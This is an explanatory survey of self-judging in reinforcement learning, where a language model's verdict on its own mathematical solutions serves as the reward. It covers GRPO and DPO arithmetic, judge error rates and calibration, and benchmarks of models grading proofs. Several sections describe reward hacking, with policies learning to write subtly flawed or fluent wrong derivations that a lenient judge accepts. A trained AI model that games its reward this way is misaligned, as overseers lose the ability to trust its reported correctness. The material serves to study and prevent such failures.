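# Language models judging their own solutions in reinforcement learning: when the reward is reliable and when it is systematically wrong

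## How a model's verdict on its own solution becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a language model (the policy) writes a solution to a problem, the solution receives a numerical score (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded solutions more likely. In much of mathematics and programming, the reward comes from an external verifier, a program that checks the solution without relying on any model's opinion. It may compare the final answer with an answer key, run code against unit tests, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) credits this kind of training with the reasoning gains of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 series. It also notes that producing correct answers takes human labour, and that reliable answers become harder to obtain as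 models approach expert level in a specialised field.

Many tasks have no automatic check of correctness. A proof written in ordinary prose has no final number to compare with a known answer, and unit tests can't check a derivation in theoretical physics. A language model can score these solutions instead. A reference-free judge receives the problem and a candidate solution, but no correct answer, and its verdict serves as the reward. If the judge is the policy itself, or a copy of the model the policy started from, this is called self-judging.

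Using a model's verdict on its own solution as a reward is appealing because of the idea that checking is easier than solving. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) uses the puzzle Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Getting 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 takes some search, while confirming that (7 × 3) − 2 equals 19 takes a moment. Checking may not be so easy for long derivations. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) argues that a judge without the answer can only assess whether a solution looks correct, and that in most reasoning tasks it is easier to recognise a plausible solution than to verify a correct one. Much of the later evidence concerns which of these descriptions fits a given task.

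Training on a model's feedback began outside mathematics. To make an assistant less harmful, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, showed a language model two replies to a prompt along with a written principle, asked which reply was better by that principle, and collected 182,831 comparisons. They mixed these with human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a scoring network on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning against its scores, a procedure they called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed the separate scoring network. After some training on human-written examples, a single Llama 2 70B model wrote four answers to each prompt, marked them out of five and trained on the result. Over two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a benchmark of general instructions rose from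 9.94% to 20.44%, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 60.27% to 57.70%. Yuan and colleagues suspected that the cause was the human-written starting data, which contained little reasoning. The marking scheme may have contributed too, since it gave points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise but had no separate item for valid reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) set out to address this weakness by having the model judge mathematical solutions step by step.

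### One training step

Simonds and colleagues used a simpler design, which is a good template for the rest. Their policy, a small open model called Qwen 2.5 7B, writes several solutions to a problem. A fixed copy of the same model then receives the question and only the part of each solution inside answer tags, so that explanations and commentary cannot bias its verdict. It outputs either "correct", which gives a reward of 1, or "incorrect", which gives 0. The algorithm uses these rewards to update the policy, and the slightly changed policy then writes solutions to new problems.

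The algorithm in that work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A raw reward is hard to interpret, because a 1 on an easy problem is routine and a 1 on a hard one is not. An older algorithm, PPO, deals with this by training a second network to predict the reward, at a considerable cost in memory. GRPO compares solutions to the same problem with one another instead. The policy writes a group of them, and each receives an advantage:

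advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 solutions per question, while *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) sampled eight. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, training caps how much a change in any one token's probability can count in an update and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

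When the judge gives one verdict on a whole derivation, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in it. Training therefore reinforces a false step in an accepted derivation as much as the sound steps around it, and discourages the sound steps in a rejected derivation as much as the faulty one. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each step separately and sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards, but this requires a scorer that can locate the error.

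### Eight solutions and one false acceptance

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a problem and three are correct. The judge accepts those three and one of the five wrong ones, so four solutions get a reward of 1 and four get 0. The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 under the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the full number of solutions. Each accepted solution gets (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 and each rejected one gets −1, so the wrong solution that the judge accepted is reinforced as much as each correct one.

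An answer key would have produced three rewards of 1, a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.48.

| Solutions | Advantage with an answer key | Advantage with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct | +1.29 | +1 |
| One wrong, accepted by the judge | −0.77 | +1 |
| Four wrong, rejected by the judge | −0.77 | −1 |

So the single error also costs the correct solutions something, because acceptance is less of a distinction when half the group has it.

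A false acceptance does more damage when acceptances are rare. On a harder problem, the judge might accept one wrong solution and reject the other seven, including any correct ones. The standard deviation then falls to about 0.33, and the accepted solution gets an advantage of +2.65, against −0.38 for each of the others. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a smaller deviation means a larger advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a general guide to these methods, discusses this effect among GRPO's biases. If the judge accepts all eight solutions, there is no training signal, because every reward equals the mean.

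Some self-judging work trains on pairs of answers instead. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a policy on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. The method, DPO, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and dropped ties. Zhou sampled four answers per question and paired one that the judge accepted with one that it rejected.

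The eight solutions above would allow sixteen such pairs. Twelve rank a correct solution above a wrong one. The other four rank the falsely accepted solution above another wrong one, which gives no information about correctness but still makes the policy more likely to produce the false derivation. DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the policy, relative to its reference copy, currently ranks in the opposite order. So if the judge ranks a wrong solution above a correct one, the mistake has the most effect when the policy had been moving towards the correct solution.

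### Measuring a judge's errors

Two rates describe a judge that outputs only yes or no. The true-positive rate is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong solutions it accepts. In the example, these are 3/3 = 1.0 and 1/5 = 0.2. The difference between them, 0.8, is the judge's discrimination, also called Youden's index. A judge that accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rate has a discrimination of zero, however strict or lenient it is.

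*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that in GRPO, the average advantage of correct solutions minus that of wrong ones equals the discrimination divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. For the eight solutions, that is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. Direct calculation gives the same difference, since the correct solutions average +1 and the wrong ones, with one at +1 and four at −1, average −0.6.

Zhou's main measure is the judge–truth gap, the share of solutions the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Here it is 4/8 − 3/8, or 12.5 percentage points. The gap is good for detecting a judge that accepts too many solutions, but a small gap is weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because false acceptances and false rejections cancel out. A judge that rejected all three correct solutions and accepted three wrong ones would have a gap of zero and a discrimination of −0.6.

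All these figures depend on what "correct" means, which *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors, points out is the designer's choice. Accepting a right answer reached through a flawed argument is a false positive if the reward is meant to track valid reasoning, but not if it is meant to track final answers. Zhou, for example, measures true accuracy on mathematics problems by matching the final answer, without checking whether the steps are sound.

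Many judges output a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and two more measures then apply. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking; the yes-or-no judge in the example has an AUC of 0.9. Calibration measures how well the scores match the actual probability that a solution is correct. Among solutions that a calibrated judge rates at 0.8, about 80% are correct. Halving all of a calibrated judge's scores would leave its ranking and AUC unchanged, but its probabilities would be half what they should be.

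Bai and colleagues found that their feedback model's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated when it chose an option immediately. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the reasoning usually stated which option was better, so the probabilities were nearly 0 or 1. They got better results by limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Their questions were about harm, so the finding may not fully apply to mathematics, but it suggests caution in treating a judge's probabilities as a measure of confidence when it reasons before choosing.

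Good calibration on average can also hide a consistent bias. Suppose a judge rates all algebraic and geometric derivations at 0.8, when 95% of the algebraic ones and 65% of the geometric ones are correct. With equal numbers of each, the judge is perfectly calibrated overall but consistently overrates geometric derivations. This is class miscalibration, where a judge consistently accepts or rejects one kind of solution more often than its correctness warrants. GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, so the bias does most harm when a problem can be solved both ways, because the update then favours one kind of solution regardless of merit.

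### Frozen, updated and separate judges

A frozen judge stays as it was when training began. It applies the same standard to a given solution throughout, apart from randomness in sampling the verdict. This consistency makes a run easier to interpret, but the judge's mistakes also persist while the policy keeps changing. Simonds and colleagues froze their judge to keep the reward stable. When one of their runs stopped improving, they suspected the judge's limits were the cause, but they did not train an updated judge to test this.

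Yuan and colleagues used one model as both policy and judge, so training updated both. The judge's agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the two rounds, a modest gain measured on general instructions. Updating the judge may correct its early errors, but it may equally introduce new ones from data the judge selected itself, in which case the same reward would mean different things at different points in the run. *DeepSeekMath* raised a related worry that an old scoring network may no longer suit the current policy, and described retraining the network on fresh samples from the policy mixed with 10% of earlier data.

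The judge can also be a separate model with its own training history, used in the hope that it won't share the policy's blind spots. It doesn't have to be the better solver. In one experiment, Simonds and colleagues had GPT-4o judge a policy that scored 50% on the test integrals, compared with GPT-4o's 42%. Under any of these arrangements, designs can also differ in how the judge reaches its verdict. Some make it commit to its own answer before it uses the candidate solution (commit-first judging).

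A written verdict is one of several reward signals that need no labels. Majority vote samples many solutions, treats the most common final answer as correct, and rewards every solution that reaches it. Confidence methods reward the policy for assigning high probability to its own words, or for having little uncertainty about the next one. Suppose four of the five wrong solutions in the example end in the same wrong number. Majority vote would then reward those four and penalise the three correct ones, whatever the derivations contain. A judge that examines the derivations can in principle favour the correct solutions even when they are in the minority. Majority vote also needs final answers to count, so it is of little use for proofs. He et al. show that training on either majority vote or confidence concentrates the policy on answers it already favoured, an effect known as sharpening.

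He and colleagues call majority vote and confidence intrinsic rewards because they derive from the policy's own outputs probabilities, and contrast them with external rewards, such as those from running a program. Self-judging doesn't fit neatly into either category. They classify the Countdown work of Simonds and colleagues as external because they consider checking an arithmetic expression trivial. That is true for a program, but in the self-judging runs Qwen 2.5 7B did the checking, and the formal check served only for comparison and evaluation.

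## What theory says a judge must get right

A judge can make many mistakes and still be a useful reward if its mistakes fall evenly. Suppose it accepts every correct solution with one probability, the true-positive rate (TPR), and every wrong solution with another, the false-positive rate (FPR), whatever the problem and whatever the solution's style. Correct solutions then contribute accuracy × TPR to the expected reward, and wrong ones contribute (1 − accuracy) × FPR. Rearranging the sum gives

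expected reward = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × accuracy

A policy's expected reward is the judge's false positive rate (FPR) plus the policy's accuracy multiplied by the judge's discrimination, which is its true positive rate (TPR) minus its FPR. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, a policy that is right 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.38, and one that is right 40% of the time gets 0.44. The FPR term is the same for every policy, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean reward. As long as the TPR exceeds the FPR, the policy can raise its expected reward only by becoming more accurate.

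### When errors fall evenly

*Rate or Fate?* turns this into an equation for how a policy changes during training. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given problem wrongly, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Under GRPO with small steps,

rate of change of p = −η × (TPR − FPR) ÷ σ × p²(1 − p)²

When p is between 0 and 1, every factor except the discrimination is positive, so the sign of the discrimination determines how p changes. If it is positive, p shrinks towards 0; if it is negative, p grows towards 1; and if it is zero, the policy drifts. The size of the discrimination affects only the speed. False rejections especially slow the late stages of training. If the judge never rejects a correct solution, p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but if it sometimes does, p falls only in proportion to 1/t. No judge can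 help when p is exactly 1, because the policy never produces a correct solution for training to reinforce.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction in *Rate or Fate?* by training a small Qwen model to write Python programs and corrupting the verdicts at chosen rates. Accuracy on new problems rose when discrimination was positive and fell when it was negative. The claim that errors only slow training is less secure. *Checking the Checkers* notes that in the same experiments, with discrimination fixed at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. It also points out that a penalty for drifting from the reference model can make training level off below full accuracy, at a level that depends on the discrimination.

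A similar result holds when the judge's scores are used without training, to pick the highest-scored of many candidates. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a simulated judge whose scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality achieved 50.2% of a perfect judge's gain when choosing among 4,096 candidates. But the simulation again assumed even errors, since its noise favoured no particular kind of candidate.

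### When one kind of wrong solution passes most often

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the solution is correct. They call it systematic if it also depends on other features of the problem and the solution, such as a keyword. A language model's verdict depends on the text it reads, so its errors are unlikely to be random in this sense. A policy can learn to produce whatever triggers a systematic error.

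Consider a problem to which the policy writes three kinds of solution:

| Kind of solution | Share of samples | Judge accepts | Acceptance rate minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 50% | 80% | +0.31 |
| Obvious error | 45% | 10% | −0.39 |
| Subtle flaw | 5% | 90% | +0.41 |

The judge accepts 49% of all solutions. Its TPR is 0.80 and its FPR is (0.045 + 0.045) ÷ 0.50 = 0.18, so its discrimination is 0.62. A policy that wrote only subtly flawed derivations would earn an average reward of 0.90 and never be right, while one that wrote only sound derivations would earn 0.80, even though the judge is good by its TPR, FPR and discrimination. If the judge had accepted both kinds of error 18% of the time, its TPR and FPR would have been unchanged, and the policy with the highest reward would have been perfectly accurate.

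Obvious errors and subtle flaws contribute equally to the FPR, but their effects differ. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a solution whose reward is below the policy's starting average generally doesn't gain probability. Obvious errors earn 0.10 here, against a starting average of 0.49, so occasionally accepting one is close to harmless, and the danger comes from accepting subtle flaws.

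Discrimination also changes as the policy changes. At first, nine in ten wrong solutions contain obvious errors, which the judge catches. As training removes these, a larger share of the remaining errors are subtle, and the FPR rises even though the judge hasn't changed. Once more than seven-eighths of the wrong solutions have subtle flaws, the FPR passes 0.80 and discrimination turns negative. The equation in *Rate or Fate?* still gives the direction at each moment, but the initial value of 0.62 no longer predicts the outcome.

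Knowing the two error rates doesn't fix this. A standard correction subtracts the FPR from each reward and divides by the discrimination, which on average recovers true correctness if errors are spread evenly across solutions. With the table's values, sound derivations get (0.80 − 0.18) ÷ 0.62 = 1.00 and subtle flaws get (0.90 − 0.18) ÷ 0.62 = 1.16. Subtle flaws still get the higher reward because the correction rescales every reward in the same way.

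It is harder to say how quickly the flawed kind gains ground, because the answer depends on the model of training. *Rate or Fate?* uses the replicator equation from the mathematics of natural selection, in which the share of each kind grows at a rate equal to its advantage. Subtle flaws would then gain on sound derivations from the start, at 0.41 against 0.31. In Shang and colleagues' simplest model, the push on each kind is its advantage multiplied by its current share. The push is then 0.155 for sound derivations and about 0.02 for subtle flaws, so accuracy rises at first and the flawed kind falls behind. Shang and colleagues also prove that training can stall for an arbitrarily long time around likely outputs with a middling reward. In this table those outputs are the sound derivations, so a stall would protect accuracy.

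Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on sufficiently rare outputs have little effect over a fixed training time. The maximum starting probability for which this holds shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. Five per cent isn't especially rare, since about a third of groups of eight solutions would contain at least one subtle flaw. The proofs concern a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, and *Checking the Checkers* reports that there is still no equivalent of the even-error theory for exploitable errors under GRPO. The table therefore establishes where the highest reward lies, but the time needed to reach it over repeated passes depends on the training procedure.

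Lowering a judge's overall error rate can make the trained model worse. Egashira and colleagues trained small models on decimal sums with a checker that accepted every correct answer and any wrong answer within a set distance of the truth. They then halved the range of accepted errors by allowing them on only one side of the truth. This lowered the initial FPR but also lowered the final accuracy, probably because the reward now pushed the model consistently towards overestimating or underestimating. Their checker was a milder case than the judge in the table, because it never scored a wrong answer above a correct one.

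A correct solution receives the highest reward only if the kind of solution the judge accepts most often is a correct kind. A mediocre judge can meet this condition. A judge that accepted 60% of sound derivations and 30% of every kind of error would have a discrimination of only 0.30, but a policy that was always right would still receive the highest reward.

### Why calibrated scores are not enough

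For a judge that outputs scores, calibration may seem to offer a way out, because calibrated scores should on average push the policy in the right direction. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, make this argument precisely in an appendix to their work on a reward model for software-engineering agents. Let r be a solution's score and c its correctness, 1 or 0. Let g be the gradient of the solution's log-probability, meaning the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make that solution more likely. The judge is calibrated if, for every score α, a fraction α of the solutions with that score are correct. From this, Shum and colleagues conclude that

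average of r × g = average of c × g

If this were right, training on the judge's scores would give the same expected update as training on the truth.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the definition. Calibration fixes the average of c among solutions with the same score, but the update multiplies each c by its own g, which differs between solutions. Among solutions scored 0.8, the correct ones may mostly move the policy in one direction and the wrong ones in another, and giving them all 0.8 discards that difference. For a calibrated judge, the right-hand side minus the left-hand side is the covariance of c and g among solutions with the same score, averaged over all scores. Shum and colleagues miss this term because their formula for the bias compares r with the average of c at each score, when it should use c itself.

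The equality is guaranteed for every policy only if a calibrated score equals the chance of correctness for each solution separately. Any solution to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, so this requires a perfect judge. If training can only shift the policy between broad kinds of solution, it is enough for the average score of each kind to match that kind's accuracy.

The algebraic and geometric derivations from earlier fail even this weaker condition. The judge gives both kinds the same score, although the algebraic ones are correct more often. Training on the truth would favour algebra, whereas the judge's scores give an expected update of zero. A calibrated judge can also push the policy the wrong way. Suppose the policy writes fluent and terse derivations equally often, and the judge scores 100 of each:

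| | Fluent | Terse | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.9 | 60, of which 50 correct | 40, all correct | 100, of which 90 correct |
| Scored 0.5 | 40, of which 5 correct | 60, of which 45 correct | 100, of which 50 correct |
| Average score | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 85% | 70% |

The judge is perfectly calibrated at both scores, but fluent derivations score higher on average despite being much less accurate. If the policy has one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of writing fluently, the expected update from the judge's scores is 0.25 × (0.74 − 0.66) = +0.02. If the reward were actual correctness, the expected update would be 0.25 × (0.55 − 0.85) = −0.075, which is in the opposite direction and almost four times as large.

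Ordinary measures of quality wouldn't reveal this judge's flaw, because its calibration error is zero and its AUC is 0.74. For comparison, one of the better reward models that Shum and colleagues trained had a calibration error of 0.121 and an AUC of 0.755 on solutions from Qwen3-Coder-Max.

Their experiments suggest that calibration is useful. Two reward models were almost equally good at picking the best of several solutions, but training improved steadily with one and collapsed with the other. The successful one was about three times better calibrated, but its AUC was also 0.095 higher, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of calibration.

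Calibration does not measure how much the true probabilities vary among items with the same score. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) studies this variation, called the grouping loss. Its example is a calibrated cancer test that gives a group of people a risk of 0.6, when everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of another subgroup does. The paper reports grouping loss in modern vision and language models, notably when the test data differed from the training data. This is a concern for a judge in reinforcement learning because the policy's solutions keep changing.

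Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that reliable probabilities for individual cases are generally impossible to obtain. A more realistic aim is calibration within identifiable subgroups. Their method splits items with the same score into groups and measures how much accuracy differs between them, which gives a lower bound on the grouping loss. For a mathematical judge, one could group derivations by method, length or type of argument. This would expose the fluent derivations above, but it could miss a flaw that cut across the chosen groups.

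### The judge–truth gap and its ceiling

Zhou's judge–truth gap follows from the same error rates. Write FNR for the false-negative rate, the share of correct solutions that the judge rejects. The judge accepts accuracy × (1 − FNR) of all solutions correctly and (1 − accuracy) × FPR of them wrongly. Subtracting accuracy from the total leaves

gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR

For the judge in the table of three kinds, the gap is 0.5 × 0.18 − 0.5 × 0.20 = −0.01. The judge slightly understates accuracy at the start, even though the solutions it accepts most readily are all wrong. If the policy later wrote only solutions with subtle flaws, the gap would be 0.90.

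Since the FPR can't exceed 1 and the FNR can't fall below 0, the gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy. The maximum is 80 percentage points for a policy that is right 20% of the time and 10 for one that is right 90% of the time, so a weak policy can have more false approval. The gap reaches the maximum only if the judge accepts everything, and it came close in Zhou's least accurate settings.

The ceiling doesn't show whether the gap will grow. Zhou calls it falsifiable, but when accuracy and acceptance are measured at the same time, it follows from arithmetic and holds for any judge, even one that answers at random. A gap below the ceiling is therefore no evidence for Zhou's account of why judges fail. Zhou also calculates the ceiling from accuracy before training, because accuracy barely changed in the experiments. The gap can exceed this version of the ceiling if accuracy falls during training.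 With a starting accuracy of 80%, the ceiling would be 20 points, but if training reduced accuracy to 30% and the judge accepted everything, the gap would be 70 points.

An average can also hide where the errors are. A policy with 90% accuracy might get every problem of one difficult type wrong, and on those problems the gap could be 100 points. Zhou's risk score, the starting FPR multiplied by (1 − accuracy), has the same weakness. It is 0.09 both for the judge in the table and for a judge with the same overall rates but evenly spread errors, although only the first judge gives its highest reward to wrong solutions.

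### When reading a solution is not checking it

The main reason to expect a judge to meet these conditions is that checking should be easier than solving. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains this using logical deduction, where a solver has to search for a chain of valid steps from the assumptions to the conclusion, while a checker only has to confirm that each step in a given chain is valid. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains, anyone with a reliable checker can build a solver by proposing candidates and testing each one, but this may take a very long time. Whether one can always avoid such a search is the open question of P versus NP.

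*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that checking is no harder than solving when a problem has a single correct answer, because a solver can solve the problem once and compare answers. Using a checker to solve the problem, however, may require trying an exponential number of candidates. The paper adds that checking can be harder than solving when there are many correct answers, since a solver needs to find only one of them, while a checker must judge any answer it might receive. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will. Proofs are closer to this case than numerical answers are, because a theorem can have many valid proofs and an unlimited number of nearly valid ones.

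A model can also become good at checking solutions without becoming good at producing them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for reward models that score a response using a language model's own probabilities. Such a model can distinguish correct from incorrect responses even if its probability of producing a correct one has grown by at most a constant factor. The theorem shows that a judge like this can exist, but not that ordinary training will produce one.

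*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some evidence from difficult open-ended mathematics. Three models checked their own solutions step by step, and the share of steps on which they agreed with human annotators was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. This is encouraging but a low bar, because the two shares would be equal for a judge that simply approved every step. If 90% of steps are correct and a judge accepts all of those but catches only a fifth of the false ones, it agrees with the annotators on 92% of steps and still has an FPR of 80%.

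Results elsewhere are mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a robust advantage for checking over generating in experiments with invented facts, but only at certain levels of exposure to the facts in training. It also cites earlier work that found no advantage on a set of factual questions, and other work in which models seemed better at generating than at checking. Factual recall is a different task from mathematical deduction, so these results are mainly evidence against assuming that the advantage is general.

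The theoretical argument also assumes that the checker carries out the check. A program checking a formal proof does this by applying a fixed rule to every step. A judge reading a prose derivation may instead estimate its correctness from the text without redoing any of the work. Prose proofs also omit steps. If a derivation justifies a bound only by "a standard argument", the judge has to supply that argument to verify the step, so checking requires some solving.

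*Proof-Carrying Cognition* lists three requirements for a verifier: its acceptances must track the truth, checking a solution must take far less work than generating one, and a policy trained against it must not be able to systematically earn rewards for false claims. The argument that solutions are easy to check mainly supports the second requirement. The paper claims that language-model judges, like every other substitute for a formal check, fail the third under enough optimisation pressure. This strong claim is hard to test without specifying how much pressure is enough.

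A judge that rarely objects to sound steps can still accept wrong derivations more often than correct ones. Suppose a judge checks a derivation step by step, mistakenly objects to each sound step with an independent probability of 1%, and rejects the derivation if it objects to any step. It accepts a sound 40-step derivation with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. Suppose another derivation has nine sound steps and replaces the hard part with a false shortcut, which the judge notices only 20% of the time. The judge accepts this one with probability 0.99⁹ × 0.8, or about 73%. The shorter derivation gives the judge fewer chances to object by mistake, which outweighs the chance that it notices the false step. Self-judging adds the risk that the same misconception leads the model both to write the false step and to accept it.

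## How well language models judge mathematical derivations

One false step can invalidate a derivation without making it look any worse. Later steps may follow correctly from the false one, the prose stays as fluent as in a sound proof, and the final answer may still be right. Researchers have tested how often language models catch such steps by comparing their judgments with those of human graders on fixed sets of solutions.

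### A division by zero

Consider the problem of finding all pairs of real numbers x and y with x² − 6x = y² − 6y and x + 2y = 12. A model might write:

1. Rearranging the first equation gives x² − y² = 6x − 6y.
2. Factorising both sides gives (x − y)(x + y) = 6(x − y).
3. Dividing by x − y gives x + y = 6.
4. Subtracting this from x + 2y = 12 gives y = 6, so x = 0.
5. Substituting back, 0 − 0 = 36 − 36 and 0 + 12 = 12, so the only solution is (0, 6).

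The pair (4, 4) is also a solution, but step 3 misses it by dividing by x − y, which is zero for that pair. The arithmetic in the later steps is correct. The substitution in step 5 confirms that (0, 6) is a solution but doesn't rule out others.

To reject this derivation, a judge has to supply reasoning that isn't in the text. It has to identify that step 3 is valid only if x and y differ. It then has to check whether the problem asks for two different numbers, because if it did, the same five lines would be a complete proof. Finally, it has to work out the case x = y, which gives 3x = 12, to establish that the omission matters.

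With 9 in place of 12, the same steps give x = y = 3, which is the only solution. The derivation would pass a check against an answer key, even though step 3 divides by zero at that solution.

A judge can fail here in three ways. It may miss the error. It may note that the case x = y is missing but pass the solution anyway. Or it may work out the missing case itself, find in the second version that the answer doesn't change, and credit the derivation with an argument it doesn't contain. All three failures produce the same reward, but they need different remedies. A judge that misses the error needs more mathematical skill, one that notes the error but excuses it needs a stricter link between its comments and its verdict, and one that fills the gap needs to keep its own reasoning separate from the solution's.

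### The arithmetic of long proofs

The step-by-step judge from earlier has an independent 1% chance of wrongly objecting to each sound step, so it accepts 0.99³⁰, or 74%, of correct 30-step proofs. Suppose that it also accepts 20% of wrong proofs because it misses their single false step, and that only 10% of proofs are correct. Out of 1,000 proofs, it accepts 74 of the 100 correct ones and 180 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 29% of the 254 proofs it accepts are correct.

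The 20% rate applies to whole proofs. If the judge instead missed the false step 20% of the time, it would reject some wrong proofs by luck, through mistaken objections to the other 29 steps, and about 35% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. The policy's accuracy matters much more. If half of the proofs were correct, 79% of those the original judge accepted would be correct.

How much this matters depends on how the verdicts are used. If the accepted proofs became training examples, 71% of them would be wrong. In GRPO, the judge's discrimination of 0.74 − 0.20 = 0.54 would still let the policy improve if the errors were spread evenly.

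In an extreme case from *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), the open model GPT-OSS wrote 24 proofs for each of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and all 48 contained critical errors. GPT-5, thinking at length, accepted seven of them, so its verdicts were about 85% accurate even though every proof it accepted was wrong.

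At that false-positive rate, and with independent verdicts, a group of eight wrong solutions would contain at least one false acceptance 72% of the time. A perfect judge would reject all eight and GRPO would make no update, but a lone false acceptance gets an advantage of +2.65, as in the earlier example. A problem that is too hard for the policy can therefore waste computation and also train the policy to write wrong solutions that the judge accepts.

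### Model graders against human graders

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared how experts and language models mark mathematical proofs. Five models each attempted 272 proof problems from ten fields, at the level of late undergraduate and early graduate courses. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs from 0 to 1. A mark of at least 0.9, which allows for a small oversight but no logical error, counted as a pass. Seven models then marked the same proofs using a rubric for each problem that described what a correct proof must contain, so they had more help than a reference-free judge gets.

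The table shows results under the stricter of two rubrics, which required judges to penalise proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them. The experts used the other rubric, so some rejections of correct proofs are due to this difference.

| Judge | Failing proofs accepted | Passing proofs accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 89.0% | 54.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 92.3% | 51.2 points |
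| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 92.1% | 50.6 points |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 89.9% | 50.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 83.9% | 48.8 points |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 93.7% | 34.2 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 96.6% | 24.5 points |

Every judge accepts proofs that the experts passed more often than proofs that they failed, but even the best judge accepts a third of the failed proofs. Under the experts' own rubric, GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38.0% of the failed proofs and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8%. Some of these proofs were nearly correct, since the experts gave a proof with one isolated minor error a score of 0.75, which counted as a failure.

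Under the experts' rubric, DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was close to the experts' 67.7% only because its errors largely cancelled out. It accepted 39.6% of the proofs the experts failed and rejected 12.3% of those they passed.

The strongest of these judges date from late 2025. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested newer ones on olympiad proofs, giving each judge a correct proof and a marking scheme. On 200 proofs, the cheap open models GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were statistically no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at matching human pass/fail decisions, although a sample this small could miss a modest difference. On the full set of 1,000, the most cautious rule accepted a proof only if three cheap judges all passed it, but human graders had still failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs.

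The evidence is more favourable for problems with a final answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find solutions that reach the right answer through unsound steps. Measured against expert annotations, its F1 score was about 0.90. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. Finding flaws in these solutions may be easier than grading university proofs. The task is also narrower, because the judge is told to look for an unsound step instead of having to choose a mark.

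For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and planted errors by hand, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, each tied to a deduction in the marking scheme. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark only 58% of the time but were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and larger disagreements count more. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the human marks that well. Planting errors controls their location and severity, but an error that a person inserts into a polished solution may be easier or harder to spot than one a model makes while trying to solve the problem.

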